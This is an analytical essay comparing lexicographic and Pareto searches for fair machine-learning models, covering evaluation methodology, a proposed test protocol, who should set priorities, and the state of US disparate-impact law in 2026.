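Although LGAFFS and PGAFFS each scored about 5,000 feature subsets, LGAFFS searched one corner of the front and PGAFFS searched all of it, so they suit different users. A developer who wants to show a committee the options at tolerances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 would need four runs of LGAFFS, or 20,000 subsets, while one run of PGAFFS might provide models for all four.

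*Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization* (2023) considers a user who sets a limit on one risk and wants the other objective to be as good as possible. Configurations far inside the limit are inefficient, and those far outside it cannot pass. With a budget of ten evaluations, a search that concentrates near the limit finds a better valid configuration than one that does not control where on the Pareto front its candidates fall.

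Comparing methods by the number of candidates they test can also mislead when one method uses less computation per candidate. *MO-CAPO* (Büssing, Schlager and colleagues, 2026) searches for prompts, the instructions given to a language model, that are both accurate and cheap to run. Its algorithm stops testing weak prompts early, so it used an average of about 90 examples per prompt, while an NSGA-II baseline used 300. With the same budget of 7.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), it tried up to 5.7 times as many prompts as the baseline. In one setting, it reached a given quality with fewer than 2 million tokens, while the baseline needed about three times as many.

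A better comparison therefore plots quality against total computation, counting every run each method needs to serve the users in the test. For feature selection, the number of forests trained is a rough measure of that computation.

### Pareto search that knows the preference

Plain NSGA-II is a weak baseline for a lexicographic search in a test where accuracy comes first, because only the lexicographic search uses that priority. Two variants of NSGA-II can use it too.

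Constrained NSGA-II ranks candidates that meet a limit ahead of the rest. It can imitate a lexicographic tolerance if the limit is set to the highest accuracy found so far minus ε and updated in each generation. The user then does not need to know the achievable accuracy in advance. The search first improves accuracy, then spreads out among the models within ε of the best.

With ε = 0.01, the program can finish by returning the fairest model above the limit. Among the five examples, that is M2, the same model that LGAFFS's elitism rule chooses. The program can also show the user M1 as an alternative. Testing LGAFFS against this variant would isolate the contribution of lexicographic selection.

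Reference-point NSGA-II, which Kalyanmoy Deb and J. Sundar introduced in 2006, takes a target from the user instead of a limit. Unlike hypervolume's reference point, this target marks what the user hopes for, and no model needs to reach it. The algorithm sorts candidates into fronts like plain NSGA-II, but within a front it ranks the candidates closest to the target first, whereas plain NSGA-II ranks the most isolated ones first. To keep the population from converging on a single point, it groups candidates that lie very close together and gives priority to one from each group.

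Suppose the target is 0.80 on both accuracy and mean fairness. Dividing each gap by the range of that objective gives distances of 0.08 for M2, 0.16 for M1, 0.26 for M3 and 1.31 for M4. With three places to fill, the algorithm drops M4, whereas plain NSGA-II drops M2. Distance to a target gives the two objectives equal weight, so this variant suits a user with a region in mind better than one who strictly puts accuracy first. *Quality Indicators for Preference-based Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization Using a Reference Point* (2023) reviews ways to score searches of this kind.

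Brookhouse and Freitas tested neither variant, so it remains open whether LGAFFS would beat a Pareto search that knew the user's priority.

### Fronts shrink on test data

A search chooses its models on validation data, where some scores are too high by luck. Branke distinguishes three errors that can result. The search may return a model that is really dominated, leave out one that is not, or lead the user to pick the wrong model from the returned set because its estimated scores look best. The third error can happen even when the set is correct.

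*Dual-stage optimizer for systematic overestimation adjustment applied to multi-objective genetic algorithms* (2023) studies this "winner's curse" in genetic feature selection, the same kind of search as LGAFFS and PGAFFS. It reports that the gap between estimated and actual performance grows as the estimates improve. The problem also affects a lexicographic search, because the one model it returns is the one that looked best among thousands of candidates.

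Models that are non-dominated on validation data can be dominated on test data, and evaluators often drop the ones that become dominated. *Multi-Objective Population Based Training* (2023), whose tests include accuracy and fairness on the Adult data, scores the models from the validation front on test data and computes the hypervolume of those that remain non-dominated. Feurer and colleagues object that this overstates quality, because a user could have picked one of the dropped models.

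*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) builds its fronts from the test scores of every model evaluated in a run, so the test data in effect determine which models are on the front. Feurer and colleagues warn that a search could exploit this by returning as many models as possible, which a method that returns one model cannot do.

They propose computing two fronts from the models the search returns. The optimistic front contains the models that no other returned model dominates on the test data. The pessimistic front contains the models that dominate none of the others. The approximation gap is the difference between the hypervolumes of the two fronts.

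Suppose M3 falls to an accuracy of 0.775 and a mean fairness of 0.790 on test data, while M1, M2 and M4 keep their scores. M2 now dominates M3. The optimistic front is M1, M2 and M4, with a hypervolume of 0.1242 measured from the reference point (0.5, 0.5). The pessimistic front is M1, M3 and M4, with a hypervolume of 0.1231. The gap, calculated from the unrounded values, is 0.0012.

Feurer and colleagues tested the idea on the German credit data, with precision and recall as the objectives. They tuned a random forest and a linear model by random search, using 60 percent of the 1,000 records for training, 20 percent for validation and 20 percent for testing.

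| Configurations tried | Forest, validation | Forest, pessimistic | Forest, optimistic | Linear, pessimistic | Linear, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.566 | 0.565 | 0.583 | 0.597 | 0.599 |
| 100 | 0.636 | 0.597 | 0.613 | 0.563 | 0.580 |
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.606 | 0.627 | 0.586 | 0.599 |
| 500 | 0.656 | 0.572 | 0.638 | 0.564 | 0.592 |

For the forest, increasing the search from 200 to 500 configurations raised the validation hypervolume but lowered the pessimistic one from 0.606 to 0.572, because the larger search gave the user more ways to pick a bad model.

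One method clearly beats another if its pessimistic hypervolume is higher than the other's optimistic one. By this rule, the linear model wins at 50 configurations, the forest wins at 200, and neither wins at 500. Feurer and colleagues also report no winner at 100, but by their figures the forest wins there, with 0.597 against 0.580. Even at 200, the forest's front did not dominate every linear model. These results come from one split with 200 test records, so they show that the problem exists but not how large it usually is.

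The approximation gap cannot be used to compare LGAFFS with PGAFFS because LGAFFS returns a single model, which has no others to dominate, so its gap is always zero. Branke's noisy R2 works for both. For each simulated user, it picks the model with the lowest estimated loss and records that model's true loss. In Branke's example, raising the random error in the scores from ±0.01 to ±0.2 improved ordinary R2 from 12.7 to 7.1, although the models had not changed. Noisy R2 rose from 13.0 to 13.4, correctly reflecting the users' worse choices. In practice, evaluators have to use test scores in place of the true ones.

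Büssing and colleagues used both approaches to compare their prompt search with NSGA-II on 12 combinations of task and language model, with three runs of each. Their algorithm had the better noisy R2, averaged over 500 simulated preferences, in 8 of the 12 combinations. Its pessimistic hypervolume exceeded NSGA-II's optimistic hypervolume in 5 combinations, and NSGA-II's pessimistic hypervolume exceeded its optimistic one in 1. Its pessimistic front dominated NSGA-II's optimistic front in 5 of the 36 runs. The strictest test therefore rarely separates two methods, even when one is usually better.

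Confidence intervals can show whether a model's place on a front is reliable. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) proves that separate error bounds for each objective also hold jointly, with a small loss of confidence. For a standard bound at 95 percent confidence, covering five objectives instead of one widens the intervals by about 20 percent. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (2024) draws a confidence region around a model's accuracy and unfairness and compares it with a band for the best achievable trade-off. If even the most favorable corner of the region is worse than the band, there is good evidence that the model falls short of that trade-off.

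### Many problems, few datasets

Brookhouse and Freitas call each of their 21 problems "an independent experiment", but six of them use the same 396 mathematics students, with the same features and the same outcome to predict.

If results for n problems on the same dataset have a correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as this number of independent problems:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

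If the correlation ρ between results on the same dataset were 0.5, for example, six problems from one dataset would be equivalent to 1.7 independent problems, and all 21 problems to about 10. If the results on each dataset were perfectly correlated, the 21 would be equivalent to seven.

Averaging results within each dataset can raise the p-value considerably. In a simple sign test, which counts only wins and losses, LGAFFS's 18–3 lead in accuracy has a p-value of 0.0015. After averaging within datasets, LGAFFS wins 7–0 and the p-value rises to 0.016. That is the lowest p-value possible in a two-sided sign test with seven datasets, so no result could pass a strict correction for testing five measures, which requires a p-value below 0.01. With eight datasets, a result could pass only if one method won on all of them.

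Repeated comparisons on the same dataset are not independent. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight-ninths of their records. Repeating a search with new random seeds measures how much its results vary by chance, but adds no new data. Fallah and colleagues note that when one dataset supplies a whole fairness–accuracy frontier, the estimation errors at different points on it are highly correlated, so better results at ten points should not be counted as ten independent pieces of evidence that a method is better.

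### A protocol for a fairer test

The remedies fit together in one design:

1. Before running anything, write down the users that the test will cover. For example, include users who put accuracy first with tolerances of 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, and users who want the most accurate model with a mean fairness of at least 0.90 or 0.95.
2. Use the same fairness score for both methods. The arithmetic mean works for both, and a second set of runs can use the worst measure.
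3. Compare lexicographic search with plain NSGA-II and with constrained NSGA-II. Add random search and a forest that uses every feature as baselines. Run every method that takes a preference once for each user, and record the total number of forests trained.
4. Use nested cross-validation. In each of ten outer folds, run the search and choose the final model with the training part only, and use the test fold once.
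5. Repeat every search with at least five random seeds, on the same folds for all methods, and report the variation between seeds.
6. For each user, have each method submit the one model that fits that user best on the training data. Report its test accuracy and all its fairness scores, averaged over folds and seeds, then apply the user's own rule to decide which method did better. Show the results for all users, since the winner may change with the tolerance.
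7. Average over sensitive features within each dataset before testing for significance, and use well over eight datasets.

Comparing the searches on equal terms takes a lot of computation. One run of LGAFFS trains about 15,000 forests, so ten folds and five seeds require about 750,000 forests for each problem and tolerance. On a small dataset, an evaluator could score every feature subset. Adult Income has 16,383 subsets, so three-fold cross-validation would take 49,149 forests, fewer than four runs of LGAFFS. The scores would identify the best subset for each user, as estimated from the training data, and the evaluator could measure how close each search came to it.

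## Should accuracy come first, and who should decide?

A fair test starts with a list of users and their priorities, which somebody has to set. Brookhouse and Freitas put accuracy first in LGAFFS. A bank, its regulator and the applicants it rejects might each choose differently.

### Reasons to put accuracy first

Freitas argues that most users would intuitively rank accuracy above fairness or interpretability. He cites no survey of users, and he accepts that some would put fairness or privacy first if the law required it.

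His stronger argument is that an order is easier to state than weights. People can easily say that accuracy matters more to them than model size, but would struggle to explain why the weights should be 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.67 and 0.33. This counts against weighted sums but not against Pareto search, which needs neither an order nor weights.

Freitas objects that Pareto search makes users pick one model from a set that is often very large. Automatic shortlists tend to ignore what the user wants. Njoku and colleagues, for example, based their weights on the spread of the results. Freitas adds that many papers in the field come from data analysts whose models nobody uses for real decisions, so the analysts never have to make that choice.

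Champion also makes a moral argument, drawing on work by David Gray Grant and colleagues. They hold that people subject to a decision are owed due consideration, which includes using a model that is accurate compared with the available alternatives. Reducing accuracy without improving fairness would wrong those people. But Champion thinks the same duty may protect them from unnecessary unfairness. The argument therefore supports choosing a model on the Pareto front, but not any particular order of objectives.

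### Accuracy depends on the records

Accuracy scores compare predictions with recorded outcomes, which can reflect past discrimination. Suppose a company trains a hiring classifier on managers' past judgments of 2,000 applicants, 1,000 from each of two groups. In each group, 400 were truly suitable, but the managers marked all 400 as suitable in the first group and only 300 in the second. One model copies the managers' judgments exactly, and another picks out the 800 suitable applicants.

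| Score, measured against the managers' records | Model that copies the managers | Model that is right about everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.961 |
| Demographic parity | 0.90 | 1 |
| False-positive balance | 1 | 0.857 |
| False-negative balance | 1 | 1 |

The second model accepts 100 people whom the managers wrongly marked as unsuitable, and each counts as a false positive. A search that puts accuracy first, with a tolerance of 0.01, would choose the copy. Putting fairness first would not reliably help, because both balance scores use the same records. The copy also has the higher mean fairness score, 0.967 against 0.952. The second model is the correct one, but only demographic parity, which ignores recorded outcomes, favors it.

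Pareto search uses the same faulty records, so it can't show which model is right either. But neither model dominates the other, so both would be on the Pareto front, and a user who distrusted the managers could still choose the second one.

### Choosing before seeing the price

In a lexicographic search, the user ranks the objectives before seeing the trade-offs between them. *ParetoChat* shows how much this can matter with an invented example in which a company must choose among 14 delivery plans that differ in total cost and average delivery time.

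| How the company chooses | Cost (euros) | Minutes per order |
|---|---|---|
| Strict order, cost first | 5,000 | 49 |
| Strict order, time first | 100,000 | 30 |
| Conversation about the trade-offs | 14,000 | 35 |

If the company puts cost first, it rejects a plan that takes 39 minutes because it costs 50 cents more. A tolerance of one euro would fix that, but the user would still need to know what they could get by spending more. In a sample conversation, the user starts with a plan that costs 9,000 euros and takes 36 minutes, then asks for one that takes about 30 minutes. The system offers a 34-minute plan for 25,000 euros. The user finds this too expensive and settles on the plan in the last row.

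Champion argues that clear requirements justify stating preferences in advance, while a decision maker without clear requirements learns more from the front. Such a decision maker can look for a "knee", a point beyond which a small gain on one objective requires a large loss on another. Among the five example models, M3 is the knee. Moving from M1 to M3 gains about 4.8 points of mean fairness for each point of accuracy lost, while moving from M3 to M4 gains only about 1.5. A lexicographic search with a tolerance of 0.01 returns M2, so its user would not learn that M3 offers another 4.5 points of fairness for a loss of 0.8 points of accuracy.

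Champion also considers whether priorities should guide the search. Guided search is efficient when the user needs one model. Unguided search maps the front more efficiently, gives finer control over the final choice, and can update the front as new data arrive. As evidence that both find good models, Champion cites Suyun Liu and Luis Nunes Vicente, who compared a Pareto method with a constrained search on the Adult data. The Pareto method found better models in some regions of the front when sex was the sensitive feature, and the constrained search did so when race was.

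Champion concludes that the choice must rest on values such as efficiency and control. But the guided methods in that discussion use weights, constraints or a worst-group rule, not a lexicographic order. In Brookhouse and Freitas's tests, a lexicographic order gave more accurate models than a Pareto search with the same priority applied afterwards.

### Fairness first collapses without a floor

Ranking fairness strictly above accuracy fails, even for someone who thinks fairness matters most, because a classifier that gives everyone the same answer has perfect fairness scores of 1 and zero accuracy. Useful models rarely score exactly 1, so this classifier wins whichever fairness measure comes first. A bank that followed this rule would reject everyone or accept everyone.

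A small tolerance does not help when the search compares such a classifier with the example models on the three fairness scores and then on accuracy. With a tolerance of 0.01, a model needs at least 0.99 on every fairness score. This eliminates M4, the fairest useful model, which scores 0.98, 0.97 and 0.97. With a tolerance of 0.04, M4 wins with an accuracy of 0.700, and with a tolerance of 0.20, M3 wins with an accuracy of 0.784.

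The constant classifier always scores 1 on fairness, so a tolerance of ε is the same as a floor of 1 − ε. A user who puts fairness first is therefore choosing a floor, and a constrained search lets them set it explicitly.

A fairness score can also rise without anyone benefiting. The bank from the first section accepts 40 percent of experienced applicants and 26 percent of young ones. It could reach perfect demographic parity by rejecting another 840 experienced applicants, without lending to any more young applicants. Maximizing accuracy above the floor discourages this, but a developer should still check each group's acceptance rate.

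Sometimes a limit on resources comes before both accuracy and fairness. Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, study systems that can act on only a fixed share of cases, such as a hospital with few intensive care beds. Their method starts with the cutoff that minimizes a weighted sum of the false negative rate, the false positive rate and the gap between groups in true positive rate. If that cutoff selects too many people, the method raises it until the number selected is within the limit.

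In their tests, the resource limit determined the cutoff in more than 80 percent of configurations. When resources covered 25 percent of cases, the method found between 41 and 70 percent of the high-risk people, while standard fairness methods that ignored the limit became nearly useless. The 80 percent figure depends on how tight the tested limits were, but it suggests that the weight given to fairness may make little difference when resources are scarce.

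### Less discriminatory alternatives

Part of US discrimination law resembles putting accuracy first with a tolerance. Under the disparate impact doctrine, a practice can be unlawful because it falls more heavily on a protected group, even if nobody intended to discriminate. A company can defend the practice by showing that it serves a legitimate business need. The challenger can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, which serves that need about as well with less disparity.

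Suppose the bank uses M1. M2 is 0.8 points less accurate and 8 points better on demographic parity. If a court agreed that M2 predicts repayment about as well, M2 would be a less discriminatory alternative. LGAFFS's elitism rule also picks M2.

The match is not exact, partly because the law gives no number for "about as well", which leaves the size of the tolerance open to argument. Courts and agencies also usually look at acceptance rates, which only demographic parity measures. In US employment, a common rule of thumb flags any group whose selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The bank's classifier has equal error rates for the two groups but would fail that test, because the lower acceptance rate, 26 percent, is only 65 percent of the higher one, 40 percent.

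Emily Black, John Logan Koepke and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that companies should have a duty to search for less discriminatory models, because many different models usually predict about equally well and some of them produce less disparity.

*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (2024), by Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun, describes a search method for lending that minimizes disparity among linear classifiers that meet hard limits on their error rates. It either returns a less discriminatory model or proves that none exists within that family. LGAFFS and NSGA-II cannot give such a proof because they score only a sample of the possible models.

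In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas warn that formal definitions of such an algorithm are unreliable without held-out data, because a model that looks fairer on the data used to find it may not be fairer for new applicants. They conclude that the law needs a standard of reasonableness as well as numerical criteria.

The law also limits how a company may reduce disparity. Singh and colleagues argue that setting different cutoffs for different groups is illegal in US hiring and credit, and they use a single cutoff for everyone. If they are right, US lenders and employers cannot legally use much of the true front that Wilms and Heitz derived, because its rules set a separate cutoff for each group.

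### The law in late 2026

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate impact. An executive order of April 2025 directed them to remove it from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. The "effects test" had been part of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, since 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the change.

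In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule, effective July 21, under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB presents the changes as clarifying what the statute requires. The bureau had already switched to looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

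It is unclear whether the courts will agree with the CFPB, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued to overturn the changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from NCLC, which helps represent them. Theirs is the second suit against the rule, judging by the title of Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

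The CFPB's rule covers only ECOA. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, and the Supreme Court recognized disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. Employers and mortgage lenders may therefore still face private lawsuits.

States can go further. New Jersey adopted a rule in December 2025 that covers employment, housing and home lending, among other areas. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it in September 2026, as Romero (2026) reported in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. According to the suit, housing and lending businesses must prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed, and a challenger need not show that the gap is large. The association argues that the surest way to comply is to make race-conscious choices, which federal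 law forbids. No judge had ruled when the suit was reported.

LGAFFS and PGAFFS both use people's group membership to score candidate models, even if the final model does not use it to make decisions. A court that objected to any use of race in choosing a model would therefore object to both kinds of search.

### Tools for choosing from a front

Researchers have built several tools to help people choose among trade-offs, but three recent evaluations tell us little about how people actually choose.

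Robertson, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework*, introduced ManyFairHPO. It uses NSGA-III to optimize the F1 score and four fairness measures, shows users where the measures conflict, and picks a model using weights that they set. Robertson and colleagues tested the search on five datasets with three types of model, repeating each of the 15 combinations ten times.

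The hypervolumes from ManyFairHPO and from separate NSGA-II searches, each for the F1 score and one fairness measure, had a correlation of 0.991. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a method that was always 10 percent worse would also correlate highly. A comparison with a standard method for training fair classifiers is more informative. In 9 of 12 settings for demographic parity and 7 of 12 for equalized odds, ManyFairHPO's models dominated that method's in all ten trials.

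The conflicts between fairness measures varied greatly from one dataset to another. On law school admissions data, a measure of individual fairness conflicted with all three measures of group fairness, but the group measures did not conflict with one another. This supports looking at the data before ranking the fairness measures.

Robertson and colleagues also describe a university and its diversity committee choosing an admissions model. The university and committee first agree on weights of 0.5 each for the F1 score and demographic parity. They then compare two models, one that accepts 13 percent of Black applicants and another that accepts 8 percent but scores better on individual fairness. The first model also accepts more applicants labeled unqualified in the data. They worry that these students might struggle and reinforce prejudice, so they keep the F1 weight at 0.5, lower the weight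 on demographic parity to 0.2 and give individual fairness a weight of 0.3.

The story shows how seeing the models could change people's priorities, but the university and committee are hypothetical. It is also another example of the problem with records, because only 1 percent of the Black students are labeled as qualified in the data.

*HAMLET4Fairness* (Giovanelli, Pisano and Calegari, 2026) lets users control which models the search considers. Users write rules about how to prepare the data and train the model, for example that a step to reduce bias must come before the others. The system finds conflicts between the rules, runs a Pareto search within the rules, and suggests new ones based on the results.

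Giovanelli and colleagues gave each version of the system 60 minutes on each of three datasets and measured hypervolume. On the Adult and COMPAS data, the version with both prewritten and suggested rules did best. On the German credit data, all versions performed about equally well, including one without rules. The program accepted suggested rules automatically when they passed a threshold, so the test measured the value of the rules, not how well people judge them.

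*ParetoChat* lets users describe what they want in ordinary language. A language model turns each request into weights, a lexicographic order, a target, or limits, and an optimization program finds a solution. In the tests, another language model played the user. It was told how well each solution satisfied its preferences but not the formula behind them. The tasks were standard optimization problems that did not involve fairness.

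With ParetoChat, the simulated user examined an average of five to seven solutions, compared with 9 to 25 with two established interactive methods, but its final choices were less reliable. When the user's preferences followed a curved formula, ParetoChat's choices were the worst of the three methods on all four types of problem. When the preferences were a weighted sum, ParetoChat found the best solution in only 1 of 30 runs on problems with three objectives. Telling the simulated user to continue for at least 15 rounds raised this to 9 runs.

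ParetoChat can also change the method without the user intending it. Applied to food delivery, it turned a request to minimize delivery delay into a lexicographic order, but it turned a request to minimize pickup time into a weighted sum with ten times as much weight on pickup time as on each of the other objectives. A user who believes a goal has strict priority needs to see which method the system has chosen.

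### Who should set the priorities?

Freitas gives the choice to the person who will use the predictions to make decisions, ideally an expert in the field. In academic work, the data analyst stands in for that person. This leaves out the people the decisions affect. Robertson and colleagues note that even experts may disagree. A hiring agency might prefer individual fairness to protect its reputation, while a specialist in hiring discrimination might prefer group fairness to make the workforce more diverse.

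The law, or a body that represents the people affected, could reasonably set any minimum level of fairness. The company could then decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness beyond that minimum, and the analyst could show how each choice affects accuracy and fairness. An analyst who sets the tolerance alone, perhaps by keeping a default of 0.01, is making a decision about fairness that nobody else may notice.

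### When each method fits

Supporters of each method can answer the main objection to it. Those who put accuracy first can run the search with several tolerances, so the user sees some of the trade-offs between accuracy and fairness before choosing. Those who prefer Pareto search can hide models below an accuracy limit, so the user has fewer to compare. With these changes, the two methods can give similar results. Among the example models, ideal lexicographic searches with tolerances of 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.11 return M1, M2, M3 and M4, which make up the whole Pareto front. In practice, the methods still differ in the computation needed for the extra runs and in how well each search finds the models.

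| Situation | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| The user needs one model and knows how much accuracy they would give up | Lexicographic search, with the tolerance measured from the best accuracy found |
| A law or policy sets a minimum level of fairness | Constrained search for the most accurate model above the minimum |
| Accuracy comes first, but nobody knows what tolerance is reasonable | Pareto search limited to the more accurate models, or lexicographic searches with several tolerances |
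| The people involved disagree about priorities | Pareto search with two or three objectives |
| The recorded outcomes may reflect past discrimination | Better records if possible, otherwise Pareto search with demographic parity as a separate objective |
| A company must show that it looked for a less discriminatory model | Lexicographic search, with a record of every model scored |
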